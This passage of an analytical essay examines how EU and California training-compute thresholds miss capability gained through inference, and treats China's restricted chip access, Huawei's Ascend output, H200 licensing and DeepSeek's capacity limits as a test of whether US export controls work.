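The European count includes some inference. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, training compute covers everything a developer does to improve a model before deployment, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also includes reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't stay below either threshold just by moving work from pre-training to rollouts. But because these laws count operations, rollouts make up a smaller share of the total than of chip time. Distilling another company's model also adds little to the total,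 because the developer doesn't have to count the operations used to train that model.

Neither count includes compute that people use after release. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and another 20% on teaching the model to reason. The total is 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning improves performance on suitable tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, so with long reasoning traces the model could match a non-reasoning model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This holds mainly for mathematics, science and other questions with checkable answers, but some of the abilities that regulators worry about are in these areas.

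Companies other than the developer may also add capability to a model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that downloads the weights and makes 10,000 attempts at each problem uses no training compute, so it stays below that threshold however much its results improve.

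Despite these gaps, the thresholds are still useful because regulators can use training compute to identify the few companies they most need to watch. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP because of its capabilities or its number of users. But to judge capabilities, it has to choose how much inference the test allows. In the earlier example of repeated attempts with a perfect verifier, the same model solved 25% of problems with ten attempts each and 65% with a thousand. A regulator who tested it with only ten attempts would underestimate what a customer with $7 to spend on each problem could do.

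## China's AI companies as a test of whether inference chips matter

China is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether inference chips matter. Its AI companies work on the same problems as American ones, publish much of what they build, and have had worse access to chips since 2022. If inference chips are decisive, these companies should fall further behind in reasoning models and agents, which need long outputs and many rollouts, and should struggle to serve their users. If efficient software and distillation can compensate for the shortage, the gap should stay small. The result could also be mixed, with a Chinese company matching an American model within months but running far fewer copies of its own.

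### Why Somala expected inference to favour China

Somala argued in 2025 that the shift from pre-training to inference would strengthen China's position, for three reasons.

- **Older chips stay useful.** Chinese companies had stockpiled A100s, A800s and H800s in 2022 and 2023, and Nvidia had made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. Because memory bandwidth improves slowly, Somala estimated that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance, often at a lower cost.
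- **Chinese models are efficient.** By Somala's figures, R1 cost about 27 times less to run than o1. If China had a fifteenth of the hardware but were 30 times as efficient, it could run twice as much inference as the United States.
- **Scattered chips can do inference.** Many Chinese companies bought GPUs during a rush to build models in 2023 and then gave up. An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, observed that many supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs were really collections of unconnected chips. Such chips are poor for pre-training, but they could serve open models.

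Somala wanted the H20 banned quickly because inference chips stay in service for a long time, so a late ban would take longer to have an effect.

### Nvidia chips: licensed, stored and rented

In 2026 Beijing limited China's imports of Nvidia's H200 more tightly than Washington did. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, or a million in all, but the companies had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In July, The Information reported that China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Chinese officials would let companies buy H200s for training but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference.

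By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* notes that the chips are difficult to use in Hong Kong because it lacks the power to run them.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales of Hopper chips, such as the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she also said Nvidia had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips. Even at $12,000 each, IFP's price for the much weaker H20, $2.4 billion would buy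 only 200,000. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the stored chips as sales in that quarter, or the estimate is too high.

Chinese companies also have other ways to get Nvidia hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion. These cards are weaker but comply with the export rules. Some H200s arrive through intermediaries. In late October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $880,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. A server with banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

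Rented chips abroad probably matter more than licensed imports. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule on data centres serving Chinese customers could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in revenue next year. That is roughly five to six times the latest annual rate of licensed sales. The article also states that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Grace Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it cites, thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China. Technopolis News is a small outlet and doesn't explain what the signs are, so this claim needs better evidence. If it is true, the controls have done more to stop Chinese companies from owning the best chips than to stop them from using those chips.

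### Huawei's output and the balance of its chips

Huawei aimed to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950-series chips in 2026, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*. Somala reported that Huawei planned 400,000 of the older 910B and 910C chips for 2025. Both figures are plans, and SMIC, the Chinese company that reportedly makes the chips, has little capacity for advanced ones.

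The 950PR, the first chip in the series, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to TrendForce. At that rate, 750,000 of them would equal about 380,000 H100s. That is roughly a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025, and less than two thirds of the computing power of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

The 950PR's memory is much slower than Nvidia's. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, gives its bandwidth as 1.4 TB/s.

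| Chip | Peak 8-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth | Ridge point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4.0 TB/s | 74 FLOP per byte |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 1,000 | 1.4 TB/s | about 710 FLOP per byte |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 TB/s | about 410 FLOP per byte |

domain-b relays a Reuters report that the 950PR significantly outperforms the H20 but trails the H200. By the roofline rule, its lead over the H20 depends on the job. For the dense 70-billion-parameter model used earlier, with short texts, one user would get 20 tokens per second from a 950PR and 57 from an H20. The 950PR overtakes the H20 only with more than about 106 users, and its lead can then reach 3.4-fold. It should also be much faster at prefill, which makes up a large part of an agent's work.

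DeepSeek's attention design suits the 950PR. The attention in DeepSeek-V3 performs 512 operations for each byte it reads, so the 950PR could run it up to 2.4 times as fast as the H20. With the grouped attention of Llama 3, the 950PR would run at only 35% of the H20's speed. A Chinese company that moves from H20s to 950PRs therefore has good reason to keep designing models that do more arithmetic to reduce memory traffic.

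The US restrictions on HBM sold separately may also limit how many chips Huawei can finish. Huawei has responded by designing its own memory. A second version of the chip, the 950DT, uses one of these designs to increase bandwidth, according to TrendForce. The 950PR's memory could be slow because HBM is scarce, or because Huawei chose to build the chip for prefill.

### How Somala's three arguments held up

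Somala's figure of 60–70% for older chips was far too high for the models that Chinese companies build. The costs in SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek R1 imply that, at the same speed per user, an H100 or H200 generated 3–12% as many tokens per hour as a chip in one of Nvidia's next-generation racks. Adjusting for how SemiAnalysis counts chips would still leave the figure far below 60%. An estimate based on bandwidth alone would also have been lower than Somala's, since an H100 has 42% of a B200's bandwidth.

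Older chips remain usable, though. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how engineers adapted DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, to run on H20s. They used one setup with 16 chips to generate text quickly for each user and another with 32 chips for high total output. The H20 was more than two years old when DeepSeek released the model. A company that owns H20s can keep using them, but it has to put a lot of work into the software and will get far fewer tokens than a rival with new racks.

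The efficiency argument relied on prices, which include profit as well as cost. In April 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). That is a seven- to ninefold difference. By a US government estimate, V4 Pro was also about eight months behind the best American models. If the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, eight months would account for a factor of three to five. Better efficiency and lower profit margins would then explain the remaining factor of 1.5 to 3. This rough calculation makes a 30-fold efficiency advantage unlikely. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American companies can copy them.

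Scattered clusters can generate rollouts, as Cursor's did, but only if each one can hold the whole model. Even at 4 bits per parameter, V4 Pro's weights take 800 GB, which would fill ten A800s and leave no room for KV caches. So small groups of old chips can't serve it, although they can run smaller models. The threefold rise in the price of H200 servers suggests the idle chips left over from 2023 no longer come close to meeting demand.

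### How far behind Chinese models are

American companies developed every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025, according to Epoch AI's index of general capability. Chinese models trailed on the index by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The nearest equivalent for 2026 compares open-weight and closed models. For each day from January to late May, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

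Open-weight models are only a proxy for Chinese ones, because Google and OpenAI publish some open models and Alibaba keeps its largest ones closed. In 2023 and much of 2024, the best open models often came from Meta, which could buy any chip it wanted. The proxy is better for 2026. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max at 150.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months before Kimi K2.6. However, the index covers only models with public test results, and American companies had stronger models that they had not released, so the true gap was probably larger.

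Other estimates from 2026 mostly fall between three and eight months:

- **General capability.** CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months older, and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder notes that CAISI may have a political agenda and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. On Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*.
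- **Cybersecurity.** The UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months.
- **Visual and spatial reasoning.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test about assembling furniture.

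Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further, concluding that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March. But a small percentage can represent a lot of progress. Edwards and Emberson found a gap of 8 points, which is only about 5% of the best score but equals the whole improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

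Moonshot narrowed the gap in July with Kimi K3. In the company's own tests, the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. It also ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Companies usually choose benchmarks that suit their models, so the independent ranking is better evidence.

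These results don't fit the prediction that restricted companies would fall steadily behind in reasoning. Mathematics depends heavily on long reasoning traces and reinforcement learning, yet it was the one area in which V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in CAISI's tests. Still, a constant gap in months can mean a growing gap in capability, because the frontier has moved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

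Chinese companies have also kept up with much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. At the rate of algorithmic progress Epoch AI usually estimates, that delay would account for a factor of 2.3. The remaining factor of about five could come from better methods, distillation, training aimed at benchmarks, or an error in the GPT-5 estimate. SemiAnalysis found that open models took about half as long to catch up with each new generation, and partly attributes this to distillation.

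### Signs of limited serving capacity

The clearest evidence of a shortage comes from DeepSeek. When it released V4 in April 2026, it warned that throughput would be limited until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship large groups of linked 950PR chips in volume (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). According to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, DeepSeek attributed the limit to constraints on high-end hardware.

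DeepSeek's prices are harder to interpret. After releasing V4 Pro, it cut the model's price by 75%, to 6 yuan per million output tokens, and then announced that the cut was permanent, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. In August it raised the price to 27 yuan during peak hours on working days (9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing) and 13.5 yuan at other times. The 1,100% increase in the title of Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) is for cached input, which rose from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan. The peak price for output was only 12.5% above the 24 yuan DeepSeek had charged before the discount.

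The peak rate is still evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips during office hours. The new rates push customers towards the night, and a company with spare chips during the day would have little reason to do that. DeepSeek (2026) presented the half-price off-peak rate as a way to schedule work more flexibly. In April the company had expected to lower V4 Pro's price later in the year as Huawei increased production, but by August the price was higher than at the release, at least during peak hours. Demand had probably grown faster than the supply of chips, although DeepSeek may have just wanted more profit.

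Other Chinese developers also raised prices and stopped selling unlimited subscriptions, according to Fortune. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already raised prices and limited use, so rationing shows that demand exceeded capacity but doesn't show that export controls were the cause. DeepSeek's statement is better evidence because DeepSeek named the hardware it lacked.

### Why the experiment is hard to read

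Comparing Chinese and American AI companies doesn't isolate the effect of chip access, because the companies also differ in money, staff, customers and access to stronger models they can distil. These factors are correlated. A company with plenty of money can hire better researchers, rent chips in Malaysia and pay smugglers' prices, so its success can't be credited to any one of these advantages.

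Mistral, a French company with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, offers a partial comparison with DeepSeek, whose access is restricted. Mistral's Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two were about level. Unrestricted access to chips was evidently not enough to put Mistral ahead. This is one pair of models from early 2025, but it suggests that talent and money explain some of the American lead that people attribute to chips.

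The restriction was also weak and changed often, and H800s, H20s and rented chips abroad were all legally available at various times. China's record therefore shows what companies can do with fewer and worse chips, but not what would happen if they had almost none. Since July 2025, part of the shortage has also been Beijing's choice. If the reported number of stored H200s is correct, their combined memory bandwidth is 2.7 times that of all the 950-series chips Huawei planned for 2026, assuming those are 950PRs.

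Benchmark scores don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Two countries with the same model get the same scores, but if one has a tenth of the other's inference chips, it can run only a tenth as many agents. This hardly matters for some purposes. Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The number of agents could matter a great deal for research. By Greenblatt's formula, a tenth of the research labour with the same R&D compute would cut the rate of software progress to 28% of what it would otherwise be. Agents have done a large share of AI research only since 2026, so the models released so far provide little evidence about this effect.

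### Whether the controls work or backfire

Supporters of the controls expect their effects to be delayed. Somala estimated a delay of one to two years, because chips bought before a rule remain in use, and argued that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 reflected badly drawn rules rather than a failed strategy. That explains how DeepSeek could train V3 and R1 on H800s. But by the same estimate, the October 2023 rules should have had their full effect by late 2025, and the gap in 2026 was not clearly larger than the earlier seven-month average. Supporters can answer that H20 sales and rented chips undermined those rules, and can cite DeepSeek's limited throughput and CAISI's finding that the gap is widening.

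Critics think the controls are creating a competitor. In April 2026 Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". He has also warned about Huawei gaining a protected home market, and events have partly borne him out. Huawei had its chips ready for V4 on the day of release, and Beijing is protecting Huawei's home market by steering companies towards Chinese processors for inference. According to Technopolis News, the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

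However, a more permissive policy, the critics' remedy, did not win back the market when Washington allowed H200 sales, because Beijing blocked most of them. Critics can reply that Beijing had already learned from earlier bans not to depend on American suppliers. Huawei's chips also remain a poor substitute for many buyers, or they would not pay three times last year's price for an H200 server. Chow and Chen add that the most advanced Chinese models still rely on American chips for training.

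The rule on rented chips and Nvidia's halt in shipments will give both sides a better test, if Washington enforces the rule and neither side reverses course. If rented Blackwell chips have kept Chinese models close to the frontier, the gap should widen once companies lose access to them. The effect would appear between late 2027 and late 2028, based on Somala's estimate of the delay.
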